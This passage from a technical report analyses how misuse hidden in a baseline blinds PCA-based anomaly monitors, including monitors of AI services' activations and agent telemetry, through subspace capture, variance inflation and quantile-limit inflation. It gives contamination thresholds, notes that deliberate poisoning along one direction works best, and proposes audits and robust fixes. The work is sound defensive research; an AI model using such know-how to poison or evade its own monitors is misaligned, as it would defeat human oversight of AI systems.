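With k = 2, that eigenvalue is 1.8, so misuse must add more than 1.6 to the variance of 0.2 along its own direction to enter the subspace. For a = 4, ε(1 − ε) must exceed 1.6/16 = 0.1, which requires ε above 11.3 percent. For a = 8, it must exceed only 0.025, which requires ε above 2.6 percent. Doubling the distance cuts the necessary contamination to about a quarter because the distance is squared. The most blatant misuse, which is the easiest to detect with a clean baseline, therefore needs the least contamination to enter the subspace. Misuse that moves an hour by less than about 2.5 units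 can never enter the subspace in this way, since ε(1 − ε) is at most one quarter.

The number of retained components matters a great deal here, because each extra component lowers the eigenvalue that the misuse has to exceed:

| k | Variance to exceed | ε needed at a = 4 | ε needed at a = 8 | Misuse hours in a baseline of 5,000, at a = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 22.6% | 4.6% | about 230 |
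| 2 | 1.8 | 11.3% | 2.6% | about 130 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.6% | 0.63% | about 31 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.63% | 0.16% | about 8 |

With k = 4, eight hours of misuse in a baseline of 5,000 are enough. The variances at the end of the list are small because normal hours hardly vary there. This makes them useful for detection, but it also means that very little misuse can outrank them. Keeping fewer components makes capture harder but also makes Q less sensitive to small shifts.

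Contamination can also change k if the operator chooses it by rule. Kaiser's criterion gives k = 2 in a clean baseline, but after the features are rescaled, 8-unit misuse pushes a third eigenvalue above the cutoff of 1 at a contamination of about 1.5 percent. The misuse then gets its own component without displacing another. A rule that retains 80 percent of the variance does worse, because the first two components account for exactly 80 percent in the clean example and any added variance leads the operator to retain a third. That component captures 8-unit misuse from a contamination of 0.63 percent, where the misuse becomes the third-largest source of variance.

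#### What capture does to Q

When the misuse direction enters a two-component subspace, the component with variance 1.8 moves into the residual. The residual variances are then 1.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the Jackson–Mudholkar formula gives a limit of about 14.2 instead of 5.06. New misuse of the same kind no longer adds to the residual. Its Q averages 2.8, the same as for a normal hour, so Q flags it no more often than it flags normal hours.

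Other kinds of misuse also become harder to detect, even if they never occurred in the baseline. For example, a shift of 3 units along the component with variance 0.1 gives an average Q of 10.2 with the clean model, twice the limit. With the contaminated model, the average is 11.8 but the limit is 14.2, so the monitor would miss the shift more often than not.

Capture can also cause false alarms. An operator who refits the components but keeps the old limit of 5.06 would get false alarms in about 15 percent of normal hours, because ordinary variation along the displaced component now counts towards Q.

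#### Misuse that lies between components

The example is artificial in that the misuse lies exactly along a principal component of the clean data. It therefore stays wholly outside the normal subspace until its variance passes the threshold, and is wholly inside after that. Real misuse would usually lie at an angle to the components, so the subspace would tilt towards it gradually.

Suppose the misuse direction is halfway between the component with variance 1.8 and the one with variance 0.2. In the clean model, a 4-unit shift in this direction has a squared residual of 8, because half of the squared distance lies outside the subspace. If 11.3 percent of the baseline contains such misuse, the second retained component turns by 22.5 degrees, halfway to the misuse direction. The squared residual of a new shift then falls to about 1.8, so Q loses most of the evidence it depended on even though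 nothing has crossed a threshold.

In a baseline of ordinary size, sampling error makes the threshold even less sharp. When two directions have almost the same variance, the estimated components are arbitrary mixtures of the two, and the monitor can retain quite different directions when fitted to different samples of the same logs.

### Variance inflation

T², the obvious second check for misuse that lies inside the normal subspace, is less sensitive to it because misuse in the baseline has inflated the variance by which T² divides.

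The five-hour baseline of requests and tool calls shows the effect on a small scale. With both directions kept, the hour with few requests and many tool calls and the hour with both counts far above normal each had a T² of 16. If the operator adds either hour to the baseline and refits the model, that hour's T² drops to 3.2. No hour in a baseline of n hours can have a T² above (n − 1)²/n, which is 4.2 for six hours.

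A similar ceiling applies to new misuse. A new misuse hour lies (1 − ε)a from the contaminated mean, so its shift contributes this much to T²:

(1 − ε)²a² / [λ + ε(1 − ε)a²]

Leaving λ out of the denominator makes the fraction larger and reduces it to (1 − ε)/ε, because a² cancels. The contribution is therefore always below this value, no matter how far the misuse lies from normal behaviour. The ceiling is 99 at a contamination of 1 percent, 19 at 5 percent, 9 at 10 percent and about 5.7 at 15 percent. Beyond 9.8 percent, it is lower than the T² limit of 9.21, so the misuse cannot raise an alarm by itself. T² then exceeds the limit only when ordinary variation along the other component makes up the difference.

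The next table shows the 8-unit misuse as its share of the baseline grows. The model has two components, and the limit for T² is 9.21 throughout.

| ε | Variance along the misuse direction | Q limit | Average Q of new misuse | Average T² of new misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.06 | 65.2 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 7.4 | 63.9 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 1.45 | 11.7 | 62.7 | 2.0 |
| 3% | 2.06 | 14.2 | 2.8 | 30.3 |
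| 5% | 3.24 | 14.2 | 2.8 | 18.9 |
| 10% | 5.96 | 14.2 | 2.8 | 9.7 |
| 15% | 8.36 | 14.2 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

With up to 2 percent contamination in the baseline, Q still detects practically all of the misuse, although its limit has more than doubled. Between 2 and 3 percent, the misuse direction enters the normal subspace, and T² detects the misuse instead of Q. At 5 percent, the misuse contributes about 18 of the average T² of 18.9, which is twice the limit, and the monitor still detects nearly all of it. The monitor detects about half of the misuse at 10 percent, and only about one misuse hour in sixteen at 15 percent. An operator who relies on Q alone, as Lakhina and colleagues did for network traffic, would already miss nearly all of the misuse at 3 percent.

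For the milder 4-unit misuse, T² never detects enough to replace Q. At 10 percent contamination, the misuse is still outside the normal subspace, but the Q limit has risen to 13.0 and the Q of new misuse averages 14.2, so the monitor misses about 40 percent of it. At 12 percent, the misuse is inside the subspace and Q can't detect it. The misuse's T² averages 7.7, and the monitor catches only about a fifth of it.

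Detectors that whiten the residual, such as FrameShield, are more vulnerable to contamination than plain Q, because the same ceiling of (1 − ε)/ε applies to them even before capture. If the six-feature monitor used a whitened score, 4-unit misuse would average 84 with a clean baseline and about 11 with 10 percent contamination. The alarm limit for that score is 13.3, so with the contaminated baseline the monitor would miss most of the misuse, while plain Q would still catch more than half.

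An operator cannot detect this contamination by looking for extra false alarms, because it can make them rarer. When 5 percent of the baseline contains 8-unit misuse, the monitor divides normal hours' small distances along the misuse direction by a variance of 3.24 instead of 0.2. Their T² is then unusually small, and only about 0.3 percent of them exceed the T² limit, instead of the intended 1 percent. The operator may therefore think a contaminated monitor is better calibrated than a clean one.

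### Limit inflation

Contamination can do harm even when the means, components and variances are all correct, if the alarm limit comes from an observed quantile. For example, an operator might fit the model to a clean month but set the limit using a later month in which misuse went unnoticed.

If there are 1,000 tuning hours, a 1 percent limit leaves ten above it. If 50 of the hours are misuse and all of them have a higher Q than any normal hour, the ten above the limit are all misuse, and the other 40 misuse hours fall below it. New misuse of the same kind has the same distribution of scores, so the monitor will catch about 20 percent of it.

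In general, when anomalies outscore normal observations and ε is larger than α, the detection rate falls to α/ε. This rate doesn't depend on the number of components or the size of the misuse. Larger misuse is no easier to detect because it also raises the limit. In the six-feature example with the clean model, the Q limit rises from 5.06 to about 20 when 5 percent of the tuning set is 4-unit misuse.

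| Contamination of the tuning set | Detection at α = 1% | Detection at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | all | 20% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |

The table also shows the effect of lowering α from 1 percent to 0.1 percent to reduce false alarms. With a clean tuning set, the Q limit would rise but the 4-unit misuse would still exceed it most of the time, whereas with a contaminated tuning set, the same change removes nine tenths of the remaining detections.

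When ε is smaller than α, the limit stays among the scores of normal hours and the monitor catches all of this misuse. The contamination only lowers the false alarm rate, to (α − ε)/(1 − ε). If ε is 0.5 percent and α is 1 percent, about 0.5 percent of normal hours raise an alarm. Once ε exceeds α, the false alarm rate drops to practically zero, and few operators would see that as a problem.

Misuse milder than the misuse in the tuning set is even less likely to be detected. A 3-unit shift along the same component has an average Q of 10.2, twice the correct limit, but with a limit of 20 it would almost never raise an alarm.

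Limits set from observed quantiles cope better with non-Gaussian telemetry than limits computed by formula, but they are more fragile under contamination. Suppose 5 percent of a baseline is 4-unit misuse, and the operator uses the whole baseline for both fitting and tuning. The subspace still doesn't capture the misuse, because that would take 11.3 percent contamination. The Jackson–Mudholkar formula, computed from the contaminated eigenvalues, gives a limit of 8.2, and new misuse with an average Q of 15.6 exceeds it about 99 percent of the time. A limit set at the observed 1 percent quantile catches 20 percent of that misuse. The formula does better here because each misuse hour only adds to a variance, whereas the quantile depends entirely on the highest scores, which all come from misuse.

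The comparison assumes that the data are Gaussian apart from the misuse, an assumption that favours the formula. An operator with heavy-tailed telemetry has to weigh this risk against the false alarms the formula would produce. Leaving out one observation at a time, as Camacho and colleagues do, does not avoid the problem, because the method still adjusts the limit until a share α of the baseline exceeds it.

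### The Geant outage of November 2005

The clearest real example of suspected capture comes from network monitoring and involves an accident rather than an attack. Ringberg and colleagues examined Geant's traffic from 12 to 20 November 2005, a period they had excluded from the data for their main experiments on the choice of k because it contained dramatic events. On 15 November, traffic across the whole network collapsed several times within 18 hours. During these outages, only two of the 23 routers carried any traffic.

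The outages were obvious without principal component analysis, but the monitor produced only eight detections in 18 hours when traffic was grouped by router, counting each flagged router separately. When traffic was grouped by input link, the number of detections jumped visibly only at the first outage. 75 of the 77 links carried no packets then, but the monitor flagged at most ten links (less than 13 percent).

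Ringberg and colleagues attribute this to the size of the outages, which added so much variance that PCA included them among the leading components. The monitor then treated an outage as a normal state of traffic. Very few observations can be enough. If one hour in a baseline of 1,000 is anomalous, ε is 0.1 percent, and the capture formula for the six-feature example with k = 2 requires a distance of about 40 units. That is far too large for ordinary telemetry, but an outage changes nearly every measurement at once, and the squared distance is the sum of the squared changes. Repeated outages also take the same links to zero, so they add variance along nearly the same direction.

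The count of flagged links is weaker evidence than it looks. PCA flags only a time interval, so the software needs a separate rule to identify the links responsible. The rule in this study picked the links with the largest entropy values. A link without packets would presumably rank near the bottom, so the software might have named few of the dead links even if Q had been very large. On the routers in the main data, the same rule attributed 70 percent of all alarms to a single router. The lack of a visible jump during the later outages is stronger evidence, since an interval with a high Q should have led to at least some flagged links. Ringberg and colleagues do not report a model fitted without the outage, which would have tested their explanation most directly.

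They also found a milder case in the main data, which they had chosen because it lacked dramatic events. In the Abilene traffic between pairs of routers, one of the first two components contained a large spike, which they attribute to a moderate event. A moderate event therefore seems to be enough to capture a component. They expected such contamination to cause both missed anomalies and false alarms in other traffic, but they could not measure either because they had not labelled the November record.

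### Aligned and scattered anomalies

The harm depends on the direction of the anomalies as well as their quantity. In the calculations so far, every anomaly in the baseline shifted the data in the same direction, so all the extra variance accumulated along one line. If equally large anomalies scatter over many directions, each direction receives only part of that variance.

Suppose 5 percent of the six-feature baseline consists of 8-unit shifts, but each lies along a randomly chosen component and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The shifts cancel in the mean. Each direction gains εa²/6 = 0.53 in variance, and the six variances become 3.53, 2.33, 1.13, 0.83, 0.73 and 0.63. Contamination of this kind adds the same amount to every direction, so it doesn't change their order, however much there is, and PCA keeps the same two components.

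Scattered anomalies raise the Q limit from 5.06 to about 11.5, but a new 8-unit shift along the component with variance 0.2 has an average Q of 65, so the monitor catches it easily. When the same 5 percent of misuse was aligned, the average Q was only 2.8, well below the limit of 14.2. The advantage of scattering grows with the number of measurements. In an activation vector with 3,072 entries, evenly scattered anomalies would add only 1/3,072 of their variance to any one direction.

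Whether the misuse in a baseline is aligned or scattered depends on its source. One script running on many accounts produces nearly the same mixture of requests, tokens and tool calls every time, so its hours are aligned. Harmful prompts that follow a single template are probably aligned too. The AdvBench prompts in Llorente-Saguer's experiments had much more uniform angles than ordinary instructions, and a few hundred of them in a baseline would all pull the components towards the same place. A mixture of jailbreak families is likely to be more scattered, because such families occupied different regions in the plots by Dang and colleagues. Misuse by independent users with unrelated purposes might be even more scattered, but nobody has measured this on the logs of a deployed system.

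Anomalies scattered in many directions barely distort the components, but they can still raise a limit set from an observed quantile of Q. Of the randomly directed shifts in the last example, one third lie along the two retained components and do not raise Q. The other two thirds make up 3.3 percent of the baseline, and all have a far higher Q than normal hours. A 1 percent limit set from these data would therefore catch only about 30 percent of new shifts along the residual directions, even though the normal subspace is correct.

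## What experiments with contaminated baselines found

According to the calculations so far, a few percent of aligned misuse in a baseline can disable a subspace monitor, and the outages on Geant seem to have done so in practice. Controlled experiments test this more directly by adding measured amounts of anomalies to training data with known labels, refitting the detector each time and counting what it misses. In the broadest comparison described here, from August 2026, PCA was among the detectors that contamination harmed least, which seems to contradict the theory.

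### Eleven detectors on data from a water-treatment plant

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, used data from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for security research. The data consist of 449,919 observations of 44 features, and the plant was under attack during 12.14 percent of them. For most detectors, the team randomly assigned 70 percent of the observations to training, 15 percent to validation and 15 percent to testing. They fitted these detectors only to normal training observations, of which there were about 277,000, and then repeated the fit with three kinds of contamination:

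- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack observations to the training data as if they were normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack observations that lie closest to the mean of the normal data.
- Feature noise adds no attacks, but puts small random errors into some of the normal observations.

The first two imitate ordinary accidents, such as a label that gives the wrong end time for an attack or a careless merge of two files. Each kind had budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 percent of the clean training set. Injected observations are added to the clean ones, so a budget of 10 percent makes ε 9.1 percent. With three random seeds, there were 396 contaminated runs.

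The table shows seven of the eleven detectors. The last column gives each detector's lowest F1 across the twelve combinations of kind and budget, averaged over seeds.

| Detector | What its score measures | Clean miss rate | Clean F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | How few random splits isolate the observation | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PCA | Reconstruction error | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
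| Minimum covariance determinant (MCD) | Mahalanobis distance, fitted to the most compact part of the data | 32% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error of a neural network | 20% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| LSTM autoencoder | The same, over 30 successive observations | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training observation | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density compared with that of 20 neighbours | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |

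Random injection did the most damage. A budget of 1 percent reduced F1 from 0.85 to 0.34 for KNN, from 0.88 to 0.40 for LOF and from 0.88 to 0.44 for the LSTM autoencoder. The ordinary autoencoder's score fell gradually and was lowest at 10 percent. Similarity-targeted injection was often milder at small budgets, but KNN and LOF also failed under it as the budget grew. Both had miss rates above about 70 percent in at least one condition.

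A detector that flags every observation would have an F1 of 0.22, because 12.14 percent of the test observations are attacks. In their worst conditions, KNN and LOF did no better than this.

The random split probably explains much of this collapse. Successive readings from one attack tend to look alike, and the split scattered them over the training and test data. KNN used a sample of 50,000 training observations to save computing time, so a budget of 1 percent gave it about 500 attack observations. The dataset's web page, iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, reports 41 attacks, an average of about 12 observations per attack. KNN uses only the distance to the fifth-nearest observation, so five injected readings from an attack can be enough to make the rest of that attack look normal.

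An autoencoder compresses each observation to a few numbers and tries to reconstruct it, much as PCA does, but it can also learn curved patterns. This may be why it did better than PCA on clean data and worse on contaminated data, since a more flexible model can also learn to reconstruct the injected attacks. Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, had already described deep-learning detectors as vulnerable in this way. The LSTM autoencoder's result is harder to interpret because the model had almost certainly trained on some of the observations used to test it. Its test data were the second half of the attack period, and the observations injected into its training data were a random sample of all the attacks.

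MCD's F1 score fell by as much as 0.13, compared with 0.05 for PCA. This is surprising because MCD is designed to ignore outliers by fitting its mean and covariance to a tightly clustered subset of the data. Tuning may be one reason, since Ozbek and colleagues tuned PCA and one other classical detector, a one-class support vector machine, but left the rest at or near their default settings. MCD was also one of the less stable detectors on clean data, where its miss rate had a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points between seeds. Ozbek and colleagues present their ranking as evidence about these configurations on one dataset, not about the methods in general.

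Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but very little noise was added. The standard deviation of the added errors was 15 percent of each feature's own, so if a tenth of the observations receive such errors, the feature's variance rises by only about 0.2 percent. Larger or coordinated errors could do much more harm.

### Why PCA stayed stable

PCA's reconstruction error is essentially Q, so the earlier theory should apply to it. The team also kept enough components to explain 90 percent of the variance, and this kind of rule makes capture easier. The injected observations came from the same attacks used in the test, so PCA did not benefit from a mismatch between the two.

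Ozbek and colleagues point out that PCA and the other stable detectors summarise the whole training set, whereas KNN and LOF depend on individual neighbours. This explains the contrast with KNN but not the contrast with the monitor on Geant, which also summarised its whole training set. A more important difference is how Ozbek and colleagues set the alarm limit. After every refit, they chose a new limit that maximised F1 on correctly labelled validation data containing about 8,200 attack observations. The new limit adjusted to any effect of contamination on the scores, which rules out limit inflation.

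If an operator instead set the limit from the contaminated baseline, the α/ε ceiling on detection would apply. With a clean baseline and a tuned limit, PCA caught 69 percent of the attack observations. A 1 percent quantile limit would reduce this to at most 34 percent at the 3 percent budget and 11 percent at the 10 percent budget, even if the components were perfect. At the larger budget, F1 would be at most 0.20, about the same as KNN's worst result. The study therefore shows that PCA's scores are stable, but an operator benefits from this only by setting the limit on data that someone has checked.

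The other likely reason is that the injected attacks do not share a direction. This is an inference, because the study did not measure directions. The 41 attacks presumably disturbed the plant in different ways, and anomalies scattered over many directions add little variance to any one of them. In the six-feature example with two components, misuse had to add 1.6 to the variance along its direction to enter the normal subspace. At the 10 percent budget, this would take a distance of 4.4 units if all the injected observations lay in one direction, and about 27 units if they were divided equally among 41 perpendicular directions, each with the same threshold. Real attacks would fall in between, since several may have affected the same part of the plant.

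The Geant outages were at the other extreme, because they all shifted the traffic in almost the same direction.

Similarity-targeted injection was also a mild test for PCA, because it picks the nearest attacks, whereas distant anomalies capture a component most easily. Someone trying to capture a component would insert distant observations along a single line. Ozbek and colleagues say their strategies are not worst cases and cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors.

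The inference about directions is fairly easy to check because the study's code is public. PCA on the attack observations alone would show whether a few directions account for most of their variance. The injection could also be repeated with observations from a single long attack. If PCA's F1 then fell sharply at the same budget, the scatter of the injected observations had kept it from falling as far in the original experiment.

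### What F1 hides

Very different monitors can have the same F1. PCA's clean results imply that about 98.6 percent of its alarms were real and that it flagged only about 0.13 percent of normal observations. Its F1 then fell to 0.77 at worst. Two quite different changes would produce this:

- The miss rate rises from 31 to 37 percent, while the false alarm rate stays at 0.13 percent.
- The miss rate stays at 31 percent, while the false alarm rate rises to about 1.5 percent.

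The second monitor raises more than ten times as many false alarms as the first. This matters less in the SWaT data, where one observation in eight is an attack, than on an AI service where misuse might be one observation in a thousand. On such a service, about 32 percent of the first monitor's alarms would be real, compared with about 4 percent of the second's.

Retuning adds to the problem because it can reduce missed attacks by allowing more false alarms. If contamination makes attacks score lower, a tuned limit can come down to catch them. Ozbek and colleagues warn that a lower miss rate under contamination may simply reflect a lower limit. An operator with a fixed limit would miss more misuse and see few extra alarms to draw attention to it. To show this, an experiment has to report both error rates at a limit chosen before the test, using only data that an operator would have when choosing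 it.

Retuning requires labels that operators lack. An operator who had thousands of correctly labelled examples of misuse could train a classifier on them, and would have less need for a monitor that learns only from normal behaviour.

### ContraLog and the limit that was not retuned

A test on computer logs is closer to an operator's situation. In *ContraLog*, Dietz, Klede and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on logs from HDFS, which stores files across many computers. Each observation is a sequence of messages about one block of data, 18 messages long on average. The detector turns every message into a vector, hides one message at a time and predicts its vector from the others. A sequence scores high if the predictions are poor or if its messages are far from any in a sample of the training data. The alarm limit is the 95th percentile of scores in a separate reference set of normal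 sequences.

Dietz and colleagues contaminated the data by relabelling some abnormal sequences as normal. They left only the test set unchanged, so the contamination could affect the limit as well as the model. The test set had equal numbers of normal and abnormal sequences, so the false alarm rates in the last column can be calculated.

| Stated contamination | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false alarm rate |
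|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.88% | 74.57% | 83.12% | 5% |
| 3% | 84.62% | 65.02% | 73.54% | 12% |
| 5% | 64.36% | 60.03% | 62.12% | 33% |

F1 fell to 62.12 percent, more because false alarms increased than because detection declined. Recall fell by 15 percentage points, while the share of normal sequences that raised an alarm rose from about 5 to 33 percent.

Limit inflation would have reduced false alarms. Even without it, a limit at the 95th percentile should flag only about 5 percent of normal test sequences if they score like the normal reference sequences. The contaminated model must therefore have scored the two groups differently. The test sequences were the most recent in the data, so the model may have been less robust to changes over time. Dietz and colleagues do not explain the increase in false alarms. They give one figure per level with no measure of variation between runs,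 so the increase may be partly due to chance.

The amount of contamination is also unclear. In the main text, they refer to contamination of the training set, but they describe the procedure as flipping the labels of a certain fraction of the abnormal sequences. The training set had 333,877 normal sequences, so a true ε of 5 percent would require about 17,600 abnormal ones. HDFS contains only 16,838, and 3,235 of those were in the test set. Unless they repeated sequences or used a smaller training set, "5 percent" probably means 5 percent of the abnormal sequences. In that case, ε was only about 0.2 percent, and the detector was far more sensitive to contamination than the table suggests.

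ContraLog resembles KNN in that part of its score is the distance to the closest message vector in the training sample, so one contaminated sequence can hide every later sequence with the same messages. A subspace monitor does not have this weakness, because one ordinary-sized anomaly barely changes a covariance matrix. The HDFS result is a reason to be wary of contaminated logs in general, but it is weak evidence of how Q would behave on them.

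### IMPACT and the cost of leaving anomalies in

*IMPACT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested contamination on eight collections of time series, including server measurements, heart recordings and brain recordings. Its method uses a few labelled anomalies, ten per class in the main tests. It estimates how much each training example affects the model's error on a validation set. If removing an example labelled normal would lower that error, the method treats the example as a hidden anomaly and relabels it.

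One experiment compared IMPACT with seven other methods that also use labelled anomalies, raising the contamination from 2 to 10 percent. The other methods generally got worse as contamination increased. IMPACT was steadier, and its AUROC rose on two of the server datasets, apparently because it turned the additional hidden anomalies into training examples.

A separate test at 2 percent contamination gives an idea of how much leaving suspected anomalies in the baseline worsens detection. Averaged over the eight datasets, IMPACT had an AUROC of 0.719 when it relabelled the suspected examples, 0.710 when it left them out, and 0.680 when it kept them as normal. Most of the gain came from no longer treating them as normal, and relabelling added little. The effect varied a lot between datasets. On the brain recordings, AUROC fell from 0.829 with relabelling to 0.714 when the suspected examples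 were kept as normal, but on recordings of spoken digits it fell only from 0.681 to 0.669.

These figures measure only the damage to the scores. AUROC is calculated without an alarm limit, so it does not reflect limit inflation. A monitor could keep an AUROC of 0.95 while a limit inflated by contamination suppressed almost all of its alarms. The comparison also did not include PCA, so the results do not show how quickly a subspace monitor's performance would decline.

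### An experiment for AI monitors

None of these three studies contaminated the baseline of a monitor that uses a language model's activations or an agent's telemetry. An experiment that did so would need no new methods, and much of the material exists. Dubey's collection has healthy and faulty agent runs for telemetry. For activations, AdvBench supplies harmful prompts with similar wording, and the jailbreak families that Dang and colleagues plotted supply more varied ones. The experiment could proceed as follows:

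1. Take 5,000 normal observations as the baseline, with separate sets for tuning and testing.
2. Replace a share ε of the baseline with known misuse, at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent. Replacing observations instead of adding them keeps the size of the baseline constant.
3. Use aligned misuse in one version, such as prompts from a single template, and scattered misuse in another.
4. Fit the monitor with several values of k, and record how much of a typical misuse shift still lies outside the normal subspace.
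5. Set the limits for Q and T² in three ways: by formula from the contaminated eigenvalues, from an observed quantile of contaminated tuning data, and from the same quantile of clean tuning data.
6. Measure the false alarm rate, the miss rate for the injected kind of misuse and the miss rate for a different kind.

Test misuse should come from different accounts, templates or runs than the misuse injected into the baseline. Otherwise, near-copies could appear in both the baseline and the test set, as they probably did in the SWaT data. With 10,000 normal test observations, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. With 400 misuse observations, the standard error of the miss rate would be at most 2.5 points. Repeating each condition with 20 random draws would show how much the result depends on which examples enter the baseline.

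Comparing the two limits would separate the effects that the SWaT study could not. At 5 percent contamination, a 1 percent quantile limit from contaminated data should miss most misuse of the injected kind, whether aligned or scattered. With the clean limit, Q should detect scattered misuse again. If Q still misses the aligned misuse, and little of the shift remains outside the normal subspace, capture is the cause. T² might then detect some of the aligned misuse, though variance inflation limits how much.

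The range of ε is wide because the true share of misuse in a service's logs is usually unknown. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of real chatbot conversations, include labels from automatic moderation tools, but the flagged share is only a rough guide to contamination. These tools flag sexual or offensive text that a service may allow, and they can miss a dangerous request in polite language. Users of a free public chatbot may also differ from a paid service's customers, and chat records contain little of the tool use that an agent monitor would measure. An operator could get a better estimate by having reviewers read a random sample of the service's own logs. If they found no misuse in 300 observations, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that ε was below 1 percent, provided they recognised any misuse they read.

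## Finding and removing contamination

Reviewers can estimate ε by reading a random sample of the logs, but this leaves most of the misuse in the baseline. If 5 percent of 5,000 account-hours are misuse, reviewers who read 300 of them will find about 15 misuse hours and miss about 235. The fitted model can help find the rest, because when misuse has shaped one of its components, the misuse hours score high on that component. An operator can audit the model, trim the baseline, refit the model with methods that resist outliers, and then set the alarm limits using hand-checked data.

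### Auditing the fitted subspace

An ordinary component gets its variance from a large share of the accounts, while a captured one may get it from a handful of sessions. To check this, the operator squares each hour's score on the component and calculates the share of the total that comes from the top 5 percent of hours. For Gaussian data, that share is about 28 percent. In the six-feature example, with 8-unit misuse in 5 percent of the baseline, it is 89 percent for the captured component.

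This check nearly fails at 15 percent contamination, because the variance is spread across so many misuse hours that the top 5 percent of hours supply only about 32 percent of it. A histogram of the scores is more useful here. It shows the normal hours in one hump and the misuse hours in another, 8 units away, with almost nothing in between.

Summing the squares by account also helps. If s is an account's total, (Σs)²/Σs² gives the effective number of accounts behind a component. Suppose the 5,000 hours come equally from 50 accounts, and the 250 misuse hours come equally from three of them. The effective number for the captured component is about 3.7, whereas it would be 50 if all the accounts contributed equally.

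The operator can also fit a separate subspace to each week and measure the angles between the subspaces. If the columns of P₁ and P₂ are the retained components for two weeks, the singular values of P₁ᵀP₂ are the cosines of these angles. In the example, a clean week and a week with 5 percent misuse share one component but not the other, so the angles are 0 and 90 degrees. With 5,000 independent hours a week, sampling error alone would typically produce angles of a degree or two.

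Real data are less steady. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a study of how to protect a network monitor from contamination, found that six months of Abilene traffic varied too much for PCA to work consistently from week to week. A large angle may therefore reflect only a change in ordinary use. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a thesis on three other kinds of detector, uses the drift that contamination causes as a warning sign, but finds that this defence makes the detectors perform worse.

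Small angles don't guarantee a clean baseline either, since misuse that continues at the same rate distorts every week's fit in the same way. A more direct check is to measure how much the residual grows when an anomaly is added in a known direction. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports this measurement for all 144 traffic flows on Abilene, using 24 weekly fits. For 99 percent of flows, one unit of extra traffic typically lengthened the residual by at least one unit, and the increase can exceed one because a flow crosses several links. But for the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, the increase was small week after week, so a monitor using Q could miss large attacks there even without deliberate contamination. In the six-feature example, one unit added in the misuse direction lengthens the residual by 1 with a clean baseline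 and by 0 after capture.

None of these signs proves misuse. *LogPurge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier cleaning method that flags a cluster of log sequences as suspicious if one direction dominates it. Three strongly dominated clusters contained almost no anomalies. One direction dominated them because a few normal messages kept recurring. Someone therefore has to read the records from the hours behind a suspicious component. In the example, reading the 50 highest-scoring hours on each retained component would mean reading at most 100 hours of records.

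### Trimming the baseline

After the audit, the operator can remove every baseline hour that exceeds the limit for Q or T², refit the model and repeat. Each round should score the whole original baseline, so that hours removed by mistake can return. The process ends when the set of removed hours stops changing.

Trimming on Q alone fails once the misuse is inside the normal subspace, because Q then flags misuse hours no more often than normal ones. If 5 percent of the hours contained 8-unit misuse, a round of trimming would remove two or three of the 250 misuse hours and nearly 50 normal ones, so ε would stay at 5 percent. Many of the normal hours removed would lie at the extremes of the component that the misuse had displaced from the subspace. Removing them would reduce that component's variance and make it harder for it to return.

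Rubinstein and colleagues saw a similar failure in simulated network traffic. Before each weekly refit, their monitor discarded every training interval that its own Q limit had flagged. When the contamination grew slowly over several weeks, this filter rejected only about 5 percent of it.

T² can find the captured misuse if there isn't too much of it. The table shows the results of repeated trimming for the 8-unit misuse, using both statistics with 1 percent limits.

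| ε before trimming | Misuse removed in the first round | Misuse removed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | practically all | practically all |
| 10% | about half | practically all |
| 15% | about 6% | about a tenth |

When ε is 10 percent, the first round lowers it to about 5.5 percent. The variance along the misuse direction then falls enough for the second round to remove the rest. When ε is 15 percent, the misuse usually stays under the T² limit, and the first round removes only the few misuse hours that are also extreme on the other retained component. This barely changes the variance, and the process stops with about nine tenths of the misuse still in the baseline, so an operator can't take a stable result as evidence that the baseline is clean.

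Trimming also shrinks the variances of clean data slightly, because it always removes the extremes. With two Gaussian components, repeated trimming on T² at 1 percent removes about 1.3 percent of normal hours before it converges. It would usually remove more from heavy-tailed telemetry.

### Estimates that resist outliers

Trimming starts from a model that the misuse has already distorted, whereas robust methods try to avoid the distortion. Many of them replace the variance with a measure that a minority of extreme values can't change much, such as the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median of the observations' distances from their median. For Gaussian data, 1.4826 times the MAD estimates the standard deviation.

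In the example where 15 percent of the baseline is misuse with a size of 8 units, the misuse shifts the mean along its direction to 1.2 but the median only to 0.10. The MAD is 0.376, which gives a standard deviation of 0.558 and a variance of 0.31. This is much closer to the true variance of 0.2 than the ordinary estimate.

| ε | Ordinary variance | Variance from the MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
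| 5% | 3.24 | 0.23 |
| 15% | 8.36 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 13.64 | 0.68 |

The misuse direction would need a variance above 1.8 to displace the second component, and its variance estimated from the MAD doesn't exceed that even when anomalies make up 30 percent of the data. Once anomalies make up half of the data, the MAD can take any value, and no other measure of spread can tolerate a larger share.

#### PCA-GRID

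PCA-GRID, which Croux and colleagues introduced in 2007, looks for the directions with the largest MAD instead of the largest variance. There is no formula for these directions, so the algorithm searches for them:

1. Centre the data on the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all observations.
2. Start with one direction and combine it with each measurement's axis in turn, trying a grid of angles and keeping the angle with the largest MAD.
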